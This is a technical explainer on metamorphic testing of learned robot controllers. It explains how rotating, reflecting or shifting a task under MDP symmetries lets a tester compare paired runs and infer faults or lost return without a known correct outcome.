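# Metamorphic testing of learned robot controllers: using rotations, translations and other symmetries to find faults without labelled outcomes

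## Why is it hard to tell whether a learned robot controller has behaved correctly?

Metamorphic testing is a way of testing software when nobody knows the correct output. The tester runs the program on two inputs with a known connection and checks whether the results are related in the expected way. Software engineers have used the technique since 1998 on compilers, search engines, numerical programs and other software, and researchers now also apply it to learned robot controllers. A learned controller, also called a policy, is a trained program, usually a neural network, that turns what a robot observes into its next action. For a robot, the two inputs can be two versions of one task, the second rotated or moved to another place.

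### A controller and its task

*Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) explains vision-language-action (VLA) models using the example of a robot arm instructed to "pick the apple" from a table. These models control a robot directly from camera images and a written instruction. At each decision, the model receives the current images, the instruction and a reading of the robot's own posture. It then outputs a short block of motor commands, four steps long in one model and fifty in another. Carrying out these commands moves the gripper, and perhaps the apple, which changes what the cameras show the model next. The robot therefore operates in a closed loop, where every action alters the observations on which later actions depend. A run is one execution of the controller, from a starting state to the end of the task.

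The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has four ingredients:

- The states s. A state is the whole situation at one moment: the angles of the arm's joints, where the apple lies, how fast everything is moving.
- The actions a that the controller can output.
- The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. They stand for the physics. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the robot got there.
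- The rewards R(s, a), numbers that score each step. For the apple, the reward might be 1 at the moment the arm has lifted it and 0 at every other step.

The return of a run is the total reward it collects, usually with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Two runs from the same state can end with different returns because the physics or the controller may involve chance, so the average return is often what matters.

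A controller seldom has access to the full state. For example, a camera image shows where an apple is but not how heavy or slippery it is. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool for testing learned controllers, therefore adds an observation function to the model.

### The missing answer key

A test oracle is any means of deciding whether a test result is correct, such as a table of right answers, an older version of the program, or a person watching the screen. William Howden introduced the term in 1978. The oracle problem is the difficulty of testing a system when no practical and reliable oracle exists. Elaine Weyuker described it in a 1982 paper on "non-testable programs", which include programs written to find answers that are not already known.

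*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, collects 694 publications from 1978 to 2012. 317 concern oracles from formal specifications, and 245 concern oracles that testers derive from other material, such as documentation or earlier versions. Another 76 rely on obvious signs of trouble, such as a crash. The remaining 56 deal with cases where no automatic oracle exists and a person has to judge.

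The survey also defines two ways in which an oracle can fall short of a perfect judge. An oracle is unsound if it accepts some behaviour that the perfect judge would reject. It is incomplete if it rejects some behaviour that the perfect judge would accept, which gives the tester a false alarm.

This scheme is hard to apply to robots. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a study of 247 papers on robot testing, lists four parts of a test case: the situation before the test, the input, the expected outcome and the situation afterwards. For the apple, a tester can write down the first two without much trouble. The expected outcome is harder to specify, and Chur and colleagues attribute this to the highly variable and continuous environments in which robots operate. In their running example, a waiter robot in a restaurant, some requirements are easy to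 check, such as a top speed of 0.8 metres per second, but a speed limit does not determine which way the robot should go round a chair or how closely it may pass a guest.

In simulation, testers commonly use a success check that reads the objects' positions from the simulator. In Valle and colleagues' experiments, a "pick up" run counts as a success if the robot grasps the object and lifts it at least two centimetres for five consecutive frames. Someone has to write such a check for every kind of instruction, and people phrase the same task in many ways, such as "pick up the apple", "grab the apple" or "take the apple from the table". Without a check, a person has to judge the run. *VISOR* (2026), which proposes a model that judges videos of robots, describes current practice as manual and slow.

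Success checks can also be wrong. The developers of *RoboBugBench* (2026), a benchmark for the automatic repair of robot software, compared their own oracle with independent labels and found one false rejection in six cases and two false acceptances in eight. The samples are tiny, and the developers chose not to give percentages. More tellingly, one defect they found allowed a robot to pass their check for signs of life while standing still.

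### Why control makes the problem worse

Every run in the MDP ends with a return, but the tester cannot use it as an oracle because they do not know what return to expect. A score of 0.7 from some starting state is excellent if the best possible controller would score 0.71, but poor if it would score 0.95. The reward can also be a bad description of what people want. Gross and colleagues give the example of a spacecraft that hits the ground at high speed because its reward put too much weight on landing fast.

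The tester also can't judge each action separately, because there is rarely only one right action. A gripper can reach an apple from the left, from the right or from above, quickly or slowly, and can pause on the way. If the tester records one good run and treats it as the correct answer, other good runs will look like failures, whether they come from a different controller or from the same one on another occasion.

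The closed loop makes it even harder to judge single actions. Suppose each command puts the gripper one millimetre too far to the left, an error too small to matter on its own. After fifty steps without correction, the gripper is five centimetres off, about two thirds of the width of an apple, and the grasp fails. The tester can see that the run went badly but can't pick out a faulty step. A controller can also make a visible error and then recover, because the next image shows the gripper in the wrong place and the following commands bring it back. A test that judges each action on its own would report a fault in the run that recovered and might report none in the run that failed.

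A controller can fail a test without being at fault. Gross and colleagues describe a test in which the spacecraft starts at high altitude with little fuel, and an oracle checks whether it lands without crashing or running out of fuel. If there is too little fuel for any controller to land, a crash does not show that the controller is faulty. A failure counts against the controller only if it was avoidable, meaning that some other controller could have prevented it from the same starting state. The tester can show that a failure was avoidable by finding a better controller, or at least one better run, but showing that it was unavoidable requires ruling out every possible controller. This is close to Weyuker's predicament, in that engineers train a controller because they do not know how to write down the best behaviour themselves.

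A run can also succeed and still be bad. The check for the apple covers only the last few frames, so it would miss a glass that the arm knocked over earlier. In the study by Valle and colleagues, two experts described why individual runs had gone wrong, and their descriptions showed that success checks often pass runs with unstable grasps, minor collisions and needlessly long paths. A tester could add a check for each of these, but each would need its own limit, and the limit on path length would depend on where the apple lay and what stood in the way.

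### Comparing two runs

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed a way to continue testing without an oracle. Testers normally set aside a test that a program passes, because it has revealed no error. Chen and colleagues thought this wasteful, so they used the first input and its output to construct a second input, chosen so that the first output constrains what the second output must be.

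The usual illustration is a program that computes the sine function. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of sin(12), for which few people could say whether −0.5365 is the right output. But sin(π − x) equals sin(x) for every x, so a tester who knows neither value can run the program on 12 and on π − 12 and check that the outputs agree, up to rounding. *Metamorphic Testing and Beyond* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2004) gives a failing case in degrees, in which the program returns 0.8415 for 57.3 degrees and 0.8402 for 180 − 57.3 degrees. At least one output is wrong, but the comparison does not show which.

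A metamorphic relation is a stated connection that must hold between the results of two or more related tests if the system is correct. It has two halves, one about inputs and one about outputs. In the notation of Gross and colleagues, for a program P and inputs x and y,

rᵢ(x, y) ⇒ rₒ(P(x), P(y)).

For the sine program, rᵢ is "y equals π − x" and rₒ is "the outputs are equal". For a robot, the source run is the run on the original task, and the follow-up run is the run on the transformed task. A violation is a pair of runs that satisfies rᵢ but not rₒ.

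A correct program must pass such a test, but a faulty one can pass too. For example, a program that returns 0 for every input satisfies sin(π − x) = sin(x). In a 2004 paper, Chen and colleagues describe a faulty sine program that gave the right answer at five well-known values (0, π/6, π/4, π/3 and π/2). They tried ten metamorphic relations from each of these starting points. The relation sin(π − x) = sin(x) exposed the fault from two of the five. It could not do so from π/2, because π − π/2 is also π/2 and both runs get the same input. Two other relations, including sin(x + 2π) = sin(x), exposed nothing from any starting point, while one exposed the fault from all five. A pass on one relation therefore means little, and it is better to use several relations and many starting points.

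In Barr and colleagues' terms, a true metamorphic relation gives an oracle that is complete but not sound, because a correct program always satisfies the relation but an incorrect one may satisfy it too. A program that always returns 0 can pass a metamorphic test, and so can a robot arm that never moves. The arm fails to pick up the apple wherever the apple lies, so its runs with the apple in different places agree and it passes the test.

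For the sine program, a violation larger than rounding error proves a fault, but only because every correct program must satisfy the relation being tested. With robots, it is easy to choose a relation that is too strict. One of the 1998 examples shows how to avoid this. A program searches a network for the shortest path between two points, and in a large network nobody can easily confirm that the path it returns is the shortest. Chen and colleagues swap the start and the destination. If every link can be travelled both ways, the shortest distance must stay the same. The path itself may change, because two different paths can be equally short, so the relation covers only the length.

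Barr and colleagues note that when a system's output varies from one execution to the next, requiring exactly equal outputs is usually the wrong relation, and some researchers compare the statistics of many executions instead.

*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) illustrates metamorphic testing with a program that recognises cats. It is hardly possible to write down what makes a picture a picture of a cat, but a rotated picture of a cat still shows a cat. The paper applies such relations to learned controllers, with states as the inputs and actions as the outputs, without assuming that any particular action is correct. The label "cat" stays the same when the picture is rotated, but a controller's action may have to change with the state. For example, if an apple moves from the front of a robot arm to its left, the arm has to reach left.

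Adigun, Eisele and Felderer (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations*, tested a relation of this kind on simulated drones that ran conventional software rather than a learned controller. In one test, two drones flew side by side over an empty field to targets 100 metres away, and in the follow-up run they flew back. For each drone, the distances flown out and back had to agree to within one metre and the times to within three seconds. Nearly all pairs of runs passed. In one pair, the times differed by about seven seconds because a drone was slow to register that it had reached a waypoint. The researchers attributed the delay to overload and widened the tolerance to ten seconds. The relation had been violated, but this gave them no reason to doubt the drones' obstacle-avoidance method.

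When Adigun and colleagues tested a single drone with obstacles in its way, they reversed the flight but left the obstacles where they were. A lopsided obstacle can legitimately require more avoidance manoeuvres from one side than from the other, so they could only check a much weaker relation, that the drone made at least one manoeuvre in each direction. If they had rotated the obstacles by 180 degrees along with the start and the target, the drone would have approached each obstacle from the same side in both flights, and they could have required much closer agreement.

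The same can be done with the apple. The tester leaves the arm's base in place and rotates the apple and the arm's starting posture together by ninety degrees about the vertical axis through the base. Gravity, the apple's weight and distance, and the reward for lifting it stay the same, but the controller receives different camera images and coordinates. If nothing else about the task has changed, which the tester needs to check, whatever was possible in the source run is also possible in the follow-up run, and a good controller should do equally well in both. If the arm lifts the apple in one run and sweeps it off the table in the other, the tester has a difference to explain, without having defined a correct reach. If the arm lifts the apple from the left in one run and from above in the other, the difference is not a fault.

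## When is a rotated or shifted task still the same task?

Turning the apple and the arm together about the arm's base gives the same task again only if the consequences of every action turn with them. The MDP allows an exact statement of this. Let g be a reversible transformation that turns each state s into a state gs and each action a into an action ga. For the arm, gs is the situation s turned by ninety degrees, and ga is the command that moves the turned gripper in the way a moved the original one. The transformation g is a symmetry of the task if, for all states s and s′ and all actions a,

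P(gs′ | gs, ga) = P(s′ | s, a)

R(gs, ga) = R(s, a).

The equation for P concerns the physics. If a command grasps the apple nine times in ten and knocks it away once, the turned command must have the same odds in the turned scene, and the apple must roll away in the turned direction. The equation for R concerns the scoring. A reward of 1 for lifting the apple satisfies it, but a reward for moving the gripper north does not, because the turned gripper moves west. Both equations must hold for every state and action, including those the source run did not visit, since a better controller might have taken another path.

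Researchers first applied this idea to learning programs in 2001. Zinkevich and Balch (2001), in *Symmetry in Markov Decision Processes and Its Implications*, defined symmetries of MDPs and used them to copy learned values from one situation to equivalent ones. Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, described a symmetry as a relabelling of states and actions that maps an MDP exactly onto itself. One example is a square grid with a goal in the north-east corner. Reflecting the grid in the diagonal through that corner gives the same task if north also swaps with east, and south with west. Reflecting only the cells would violate the equation for P.

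If the source run starts in s, the follow-up run must start in gs. If the tester draws start states at random, gs must be as likely as s. *Beyond Topology* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on walking robots, adds that the conditions for ending a run must respect the symmetry too. These conditions are easy to forget because they are often in the simulator's settings rather than the visible scene. If a run ends when the robot leaves a marked area, that area must move with the scene, but a time limit stays the same.

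Wei and colleagues include in the state anything else that might have a side or a direction, such as the walking command and any broken joint. Their assumptions concern probabilities, so a single run can still be asymmetric. For example, if every joint is equally likely to fail, the set of tasks as a whole is symmetric even though a robot with a dead joint on its right is not. The mirrored follow-up run for that robot needs a dead joint on the left.

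Symmetries form groups. A group is a set of transformations with three properties: doing one after another gives a transformation in the set, doing nothing is in the set, and each transformation has an inverse in the set that undoes it. *Symmetries Here and There, Combined Everywhere* (Hadjiloizou, Pérez-Dattari and Jaquier, 2026) applies this notion to robots. The turns by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group of four, and a reflection and doing nothing form a group of two. *Symmetry-Guided Memory Augmentation for Efficient Locomotion Learning* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes four-legged robots as approximately symmetric under left-right reflection, front-hind reflection and a half turn, and humanoids as typically symmetric only under left-right reflection. Groups save the tester work because if a quarter turn satisfies the two equations, the half turn and the three-quarter turn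 do too, and one source run yields three follow-up runs.

### Why the best achievable return stays the same

Let V*(s) be the highest average return that any controller can achieve from state s. A standard procedure, value iteration, computes it by looking one step further ahead in each round. It starts with V₀(s) = 0 for every state and then repeats

Vₙ₊₁(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Vₙ(s′) ].

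Vₙ(s) is the best average return obtainable in n steps. If rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, Vₙ approaches V* as n grows.

The proof that V*(gs) = V*(s) goes by induction on n. In round 0 both sides are 0. Now suppose that Vₙ(gs) = Vₙ(s) for every state. Since g is reversible, every action in gs is ga for exactly one a, and every next state is gs′ for exactly one s′. Therefore

Vₙ₊₁(gs) = maxₐ [ R(gs, ga) + γ Σₛ′ P(gs′ | gs, ga) Vₙ(gs′) ]

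= maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Vₙ(s′) ] = Vₙ₊₁(s).

The second line follows from the two symmetry equations and the assumption about round n. The equality holds in every round, so it holds in the limit. Ravindran and Barto proved a more general result in this way. Zhen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a shorter proof in *Reflex*, which uses the fact that V* is the only function that a round of value iteration leaves unchanged. A round also leaves the function V*(gs) unchanged, so the two functions must be the same.

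A four-state task from Ravindran and Barto illustrates how symmetric states have equal values. From s₁, action a₁ leads to s₂ with probability 0.8 and to s₃ with probability 0.2, and action a₂ swaps these probabilities. From s₂, a₁ reaches the goal s₄ with probability 0.8 and a₂ reaches it with probability 0.2; otherwise, the task returns to s₁. In s₃, the two actions exchange roles. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. The symmetry exchanges s₂ with s₃ and a₁ with a₂, and leaves s₁ and s₄ unchanged. With γ = 0.9, three rounds of value iteration give 0.93 for both s₂ and s₃ and 0.72 for s₁. With more rounds, these values converge to 0.95 and 0.86, respectively. The values of s₂ and s₃ are equal in every round, although a₁ is the better action in s₂ and a₂ is the better action in s₃.

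V* describes the best possible controller, but the controller under test may come close to V* in the source run and fall far short of it in the follow-up run. In *Metamorphic Relations for Enhancing System Understanding and Use*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues note that symmetric laws do not guarantee symmetric behaviour in nature either.

### Must a good controller act symmetrically?

Let Q*(s, a) be the best average return obtainable after taking action a in state s. The substitution used for V* also gives Q*(gs, ga) = Q*(s, a). So if a is a best action in s, then ga is a best action in gs. *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2025) gives the example of a robot whose best action is to lower its right foot when balanced on its left, and to lower its left foot when balanced on its right.

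A policy π is equivariant if π(gs) = gπ(s), meaning that transforming its input transforms its output correspondingly. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the optimal policy of a symmetric MDP is equivariant, which is true if every state has exactly one best action. But if reaching for the apple from the left and from above are equally good, an arm that reaches from the left in s and from above in gs is optimal in both states without being equivariant.

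However, at least one optimal policy is always equivariant. If each state has finitely many best actions, the policy π that chooses among them with equal probability is both optimal and equivariant. The best actions in gs are the transformed best actions of s, so π gives ga in gs the same probability as a in s. Zhen and colleagues make this argument for policies that randomise. With continuous motor commands, a state can have infinitely many best actions, and "equal probability" may then have no clear meaning. If the group is finite, any optimal policy can still be made equivariant by picking a transformation h from the group at random, looking up what the policy does in hs, and undoing h on the resulting action. The result is always a best action in s, and averaging over the group removes any preference for one version of the scene.

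Some tasks have an equivariant optimal policy only if the policy can choose at random. In the four-state task, g leaves s₁ unchanged but exchanges a₁ and a₂, so an equivariant policy must take each action half the time in s₁. The same problem arises when a wheeled robot has a round obstacle straight ahead and the goal behind the obstacle. The scene is its own mirror image, and passing on the left is as good as passing on the right, but an equivariant policy that doesn't randomise can only drive straight on, reverse or stop. *Multi-Group Equivariant Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning in Robot Manipulation* (2025) and Zhen and colleagues both state that a deterministic equivariant optimal policy exists, but the obstacle task is a counterexample. Zhen and colleagues put all actions in a fixed order, choose the first of the best ones, and assume that g preserves the order, which is false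 when g exchanges left and right.

### A robot on a flat floor

Suppose a wheeled robot is driving towards a goal five metres away, and the straight line there crosses the corner of a box on the robot's right. The robot has begun to turn left. The x-axis points east and the y-axis north, and the robot measures angles anticlockwise from east. The box is 1 metre long and 0.4 metres wide. The tester rotates the whole scene 90 degrees anticlockwise about the origin, which moves each point (x, y) to (−y, x), and then shifts the scene 10 metres east.

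| Component | Original | After the turn | After the turn and the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's position (m) | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (9, 2) |
| Robot's velocity (m/s) | (0.4, 0.3) | (−0.3, 0.4) | (−0.3, 0.4) |
| Robot's heading | 37° | 127° | 127° |
| Robot's angular velocity (rad/s) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Centre of the box (m) | (4, 2) | (−2, 4) | (8, 4) |
| Direction of the box's long side | 0° | 90° | 90° |
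| Goal (m) | (6, 4) | (−4, 6) | (6, 6) |
| Action: forward speed (m/s) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Action: turning speed (rad/s) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The tester can check one short step by hand, ignoring the slight curve in the path. In a tenth of a second, the original robot moves to (2.04, 1.03) and the transformed robot to (8.97, 2.04). Turning and shifting the first point gives the second, as the equation for P requires. If the reward is the distance gained towards the goal, both robots earn 0.05, because both are now 4.95 metres away.

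The action stays the same only because this robot's commands, "forward" and "turn", are relative to its own body. If a robot instead took velocity commands in floor coordinates, the command (0.4, 0.3) would have to become (−0.3, 0.4).

A tester can easily apply the 10-metre shift to the velocity as well as the positions, which gives (9.7, 0.4), a robot moving at almost 10 metres per second. Shifting before turning puts the robot at (−1, 12) instead of (9, 2), but either order works if it is the same for every object. If the simulator ends any run in which x exceeds 8 metres, a follow-up run that starts at (9, 2) will end before the robot moves.

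### How each quantity transforms

The same procedure applies to other robots and symmetries. In the table below, Q is the matrix that rotates a vector by the angle α about the vertical axis through the origin. The mirror is the vertical plane containing the x-axis, so reflection changes the sign of y.

| Quantity | Translation by d | Rotation by α | Reflection | Exchange of identical objects or limbs |
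|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position p | p + d | Qp | (x, −y, z) | The two positions trade places |
| Linear velocity v | v | Qv | (vₓ, −v_y, v_z) | The two velocities trade places |
| Heading θ, measured from the x-axis | θ | θ + α | −θ | The two headings trade places |
| Angular velocity ω | ω | Qω; the turning speed about the vertical stays the same | (−ωₓ, ω_y, −ω_z) | The two angular velocities trade places |
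| Joint commands | Same, if the base moves too | Same, if the base turns too; if it stays fixed, add α to the target angle of a vertical base joint | Left and right joints trade places, some with a change of sign | The limbs' commands trade places, some with a change of sign |
| Camera image | Same, if the camera moves too | Same, if the camera turns too; turned by α, if a fixed camera looks straight down on the axis | Flipped left to right, if the camera lies in the mirror plane | Same for identical objects; for limbs, follow the accompanying reflection or turn |

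Angular velocity under reflection causes the most trouble. It is a vector along the axis of spin, and it looks as if it should transform like any other vector. But a car turning left appears in a mirror as a car turning right, although its vertical axis of spin looks the same. The reason is that angular velocity comes from a cross product of two ordinary vectors. For a reflection matrix M and vectors a and b,

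(Ma) × (Mb) = det(M) M(a × b) = −M(a × b),

because the determinant of a reflection is −1. The right rule is therefore ω → −Mω. *On discrete symmetries of robotics systems* (2023) puts the determinant into the formula, ω → det(M) Mω, which then also covers rotations, whose determinant is +1.

When the tester reflects the wheeled robot, its angular velocity should change from 0.2 to −0.2. The rule for ordinary vectors leaves it at 0.2, so the robot starts the follow-up run turning towards the mirrored box on its left instead of away from it. If it then hits the box, the tester's sign error has caused the violation. Wei and colleagues use separate sign rules for linear velocity and gravity, for angular velocity, and for the joints. Their controller also receives thirty frames of past observations and actions, covering about 0.6 seconds, and the transformation has to be applied to each frame.

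A reflection changes the heading θ to −θ only if the mirror contains the direction from which the robot measures its heading. If that direction is the x-axis and the mirror reverses x instead of y, θ becomes 180° − θ.

Reflection raises a further problem for a robot with limbs, because the tester cannot reflect the machine itself. *Morphological Symmetries in Robotics* (2024) illustrates a solution with the humanoid robot Atlas. The tester reflects the surroundings and puts the robot into a pose that imitates its mirror image, repositioning the body and exchanging the left and right joint angles. This works only if the two sides match in build and mass distribution. Hadjiloizou and colleagues describe the exchange as a permutation with signs, in which a joint angle changes sign if the positive directions of the two joints are not mirror images of each other. For example, if both shoulders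 swing about a vertical axis and anticlockwise is positive for both, swinging the left arm outwards by 30 degrees is +30, and the mirrored movement of the right arm is −30. If outwards is positive for both, the sign stays the same.

Exchanging two identical objects is simpler, since it changes only the order in which the state lists them. If the reward depends on one named object, such as cube A, the exchange must also rename that object in the instruction.

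For controllers that see only part of the state, *Multi-Group Equivariant Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning in Robot Manipulation* adds two requirements. The robot must be as likely to observe go in state gs as o in state s, where go is the transformed observation, and the controller's initial uncertainty about the state must be symmetric. A camera fixed beside the table usually breaks the first requirement when the apple and the arm turn. The arm may now hide the apple, and no operation on the pixels of the old image produces the new one. The physics and the reward are still symmetric, but the best controller that works from those images may do worse in the follow-up run. The best returns are then certain to be equal only for a controller with access to the full state.

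### Moving only the target

Robot tests often move the goal and leave everything else in place. Suppose the tester moves only the goal in the original flat-floor scene, from (6, 4) to (6, 6). The robot is now 6.4 metres from the goal instead of 5, and the straight line between them no longer touches the box. The best achievable return need not stay the same, so a different score is not evidence of a fault in the controller.

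*Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a less obvious version of the problem. The state contains only the positions and directions of a robot and its goal, while an obstacle is part of the surroundings. Rotating the state by 90 degrees therefore moves the robot and the goal but not the obstacle. The rotated action still works from one starting point but drives the robot into the obstacle from another. Because the value of a state depends on the states that can follow it, a failure of symmetry only near the obstacle can also change the best return from places far away.

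Two states can have the same cost without being equivalent. Hadjiloizou and colleagues use the term "task-induced symmetry" for a transformation that leaves the cost of a state unchanged. If the cost is the distance to the goal, all points on a circle around the goal have the same cost, but the box may block the way from some of them. To use such a transformation in a test, the tester still has to show that the equation for P holds.

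The safe rule is to rotate the entire world and keep all distances and relative positions the same, as Zhou and colleagues describe for a test of simulated drones. Moving only the target can be equivalent if everything else looks the same after the transformation. For example, Ravindran and Barto move the goal of an empty square grid from the north-east to the south-east corner. The result is the old task with north and south exchanged, because reflecting an empty square changes only the position of the goal. The robot's start has to be reflected too, because a robot that starts next to the north-east corner is close to the old goal but far from the new one.

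Strictly, the grid with its goal in another corner is a second MDP, not another state of the first. Bao and colleagues define symmetry between two tasks for such cases, with transition probabilities P′ and rewards R′ for the second task:

P′(gs′ | gs, ga) = P(s′ | s, a) and R′(gs, ga) = R(s, a).

The same induction shows that the best return from gs in the second task equals the best return from s in the first. In their example, a four-legged robot with a failed left front knee walks to a goal on its left. In the mirrored task, the robot has a failed right front knee and the goal is on its right. A tester who mirrors the goal but leaves the failed knee on the left has made a new task, which may be easier or harder than the original.

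## What does a disagreement between the two runs prove?

If both symmetry equations hold exactly and the source and follow-up runs still differ, what the difference proves depends on what the tester compared. *MDPMORPH* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing learned controllers, sorts metamorphic relations by how much of a run they cover: one step, several steps or the whole run. A similar division works for symmetries. In the table below, V^π(s) is the average return that the controller π collects from state s, and τ(s) is its path from s, the whole sequence of states and actions.

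| Level | Relation | What a violation establishes under exact symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Action | π(gs) = gπ(s) | The controller is not equivariant. If s has only one best action, the controller chose a worse one in s or in gs. |
| Trajectory | τ(gs) = gτ(s) | The controller is not equivariant in some state that it visited. |
| Outcome | V^π(gs) = V^π(s) | In the version with the lower return, the controller falls short of the best possible return by at least the difference. |

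The trajectory formula assumes that neither the physics nor the controller involves chance. If either does, the relation has to compare probabilities, so the follow-up run must be as likely to take the path gτ as the source run is to take τ.

A controller that satisfies the action-level relation in every state also satisfies the other two. Wei and colleagues state this for returns, and it follows from the same induction that proved V*(gs) = V*(s), with the controller's own action in place of the best one. So if the average returns differ, the controller must have acted asymmetrically in some state, though acting asymmetrically doesn't always lower its return.

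### Two ways round a wall

A robot has to reach a goal six metres straight ahead. Halfway there, a wall two metres wide blocks its path, extending 0.5 metres to the left of the straight line and 1.5 metres to the right. If we ignore the robot's width, the route around the left end is 6.08 metres and the route around the right end is 6.71 metres. In the source run, the robot goes left. The tester then mirrors the scene, which puts the shorter route on the right, but the robot goes left again.

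This pair of runs violates the action-level and trajectory-level relations, but whether the robot did anything wrong depends on the reward. If the robot earns 1 for reaching the goal within a minute, with no discounting, it earns 1 in both runs, the most any controller could earn. If it also loses 1 for every metre driven, it earns 0.63 less in the follow-up run than in the source run, and it could have avoided that loss by going right. Only the outcome-level relation distinguishes these two cases.

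If a is the only best action in s, then ga is the only best action in gs. An action-level violation therefore proves that the controller chose a worse action in at least one of the two states. The tester does not learn which state it was, or how much worse the action was. For example, steering at 0.31 radians instead of 0.30 may lengthen the path by only a millimetre.

If several actions are equally good, a controller can be optimal and still not choose the mirrored action when its situation is mirrored. *SWAP* (2026), which trains robots for parkour, therefore adds a separate constraint that requires the mirrored choice.

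Gross and colleagues write the logic of a violation as

rᵢ(x, y) ∧ ¬rₒ(P(x), P(y)) ⇒ P is not correct.

A disagreement between the two runs proves a fault only if every correct program satisfies the relation. Good controllers don't have to satisfy it for single actions, so a tester who compares single actions will report faults that don't exist.

Testers can respond by tolerating differences up to some threshold. Li and colleagues set their thresholds by running the original controller and deliberately damaged copies of it, then searching for values that raise no alarm for the original and catch as many of the damaged copies as possible. This assumes the original is correct, so, as they point out, the thresholds are only good for testing later versions of the same controller. An alarm then means that a new version differs from the old one by more than the old one's normal variation. The test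 can't reveal a fault that the old version already had.

I find it more informative to check whether the asymmetry costs anything, which is what

*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* tests whether a controller scores higher when it is forced to obey rules derived from symmetry. In one example, a Pac-Man controller has learned not to walk north into a wall when there is no food to the north. Symmetry gives an equivalent rule for each of the other three directions. The procedure forces the controller to obey all four rules for 250 games and reports a weakness only if it scores significantly higher than the unforced controller.

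### When the scene is its own mirror image

When a round obstacle is straight ahead of the robot, the reflection g leaves the state unchanged (gs = s). The action-level relation then becomes π(s) = gπ(s), which only a steering angle of 0 satisfies. A deterministic robot that steers around the obstacle therefore violates the relation, and a tester who treated this as a fault would reject a robot that works.

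Abreu, Reis and Lau (2023), in *Addressing imperfect symmetry*, call such states neutral. Their example is a humanoid that stands in a symmetric pose and is about to take its first step. Lifting the left foot is the mirror image of lifting the right, so an equivariant deterministic controller can do neither. It can jump with both legs, but it will land in another neutral state. If the state and the action are both their own mirror images, the physics favours neither side, so the robot stays in neutral states until noise pushes it out.

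*Leveraging Symmetry in RL-based Legged Locomotion Control* (2024) avoids the problem by adding a gait phase to the state, a clock that sets the rhythm of the legs. Its mirror transformation also changes the phase, so a robot in a symmetric pose is no longer in a neutral state. A tester who mirrors such a robot has to change the phase too.

The problem extends beyond the axis, because neural networks usually compute continuous functions, so a small change in input causes only a small change in output. In *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Zou, Lyu and colleagues trained simulated cars to drive round an obstacle in the middle of the road. All the controllers steered left from the left side of the road and right from the right side. Near the centre, the continuous controllers steered at the angles in between, including straight ahead. The researchers then tested a wheeled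 robot that followed a straight line towards a square obstacle. With a continuous controller, the robot avoided the obstacle when it started from the side but hit it when it started from the centre. The robot avoided the obstacle from every starting position when its controller could jump from steering left to steering right.

This argument holds without symmetry. *Stability and stabilization*, a paper on control theory, illustrates it with a dog that wants to reach a cat behind an obstacle. At some position, the dog's choice has to switch abruptly from left to right. The switch can lie anywhere that both routes are acceptable. Suppose a robot switches three centimetres to the right of the mirror axis. For every start less than three centimetres from the axis, it goes left in both the original and the mirrored scene. Each of these pairs violates the action-level relation, although the two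 routes are almost the same length.

An outcome-level test can't help in a neutral state, because mirroring that state leaves it unchanged, so the tester runs the same test twice. Random starting positions will seldom reveal the collision either. In Zou and colleagues' simulations, the dangerous starting positions lay within a centimetre of the centre.

### Comparing probabilities of actions

For a controller that chooses at random, the action-level relation is

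π(ga | gs) = π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. In a neutral state, this requires only that an action and its mirror image be equally likely. A robot that steers 0.4 radians to the left half the time and 0.4 radians to the right half the time satisfies the relation and gets round the obstacle. Once it has moved a little to one side, it is no longer in a neutral state and can keep to that side.

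The tester has to compare the whole distributions, because controllers that behave differently can have the same average. A robot that steers at 0.4 and −0.4 equally often has an average of 0, and so does one that always drives straight into the obstacle. The same problem affects controllers whose steering angles follow a single bell curve. Zhen and colleagues show that the centre m(s) of an equivariant bell curve satisfies m(gs) = gm(s). In a neutral state, the centre is therefore 0, and the most likely action is to drive straight into the obstacle. Zou and colleagues propose a controller that combines several bell curves and uses the centre of the one with the greatest weight. It picks a side every time, so it avoids the obstacle but violates the action-level relation.

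Comparing distributions removes the false alarm for a robot that chooses its side at random, but not for one that always goes left, even though that robot may be just as good.

### How much return did the controller lose?

The outcome-level relation supports a stronger conclusion. Let the shortfall of a controller in state s be V*(s) − V^π(s), the difference between the best achievable return and its own. In the transformed state, the shortfall is

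V*(gs) − V^π(gs) = V*(s) − V^π(gs) ≥ V^π(s) − V^π(gs).

The equality holds because V*(gs) = V*(s). The inequality holds because no controller can collect more than V*(s) on average from s. The tester can estimate both terms on the right by running the controller, without knowing V*.

Suppose the arm earns 1 for lifting the apple and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, so that its average return is its probability of success. This probability is 0.96 in the original scene and 0.71 in the turned one. The best controller has at least a 0.96 probability of success in the original scene and, by symmetry, in the turned one too. So of the arm's 0.29 failure probability in the turned scene, at least 0.25 was avoidable. The test can't show whether the remaining 0.04 was. If some controller always succeeds, the arm falls short of the best controller by 0.29 in the turned scene and 0.04 in the original.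 If the apple slips away 4% of the time whatever the arm does, the shortfalls are 0.25 and 0.

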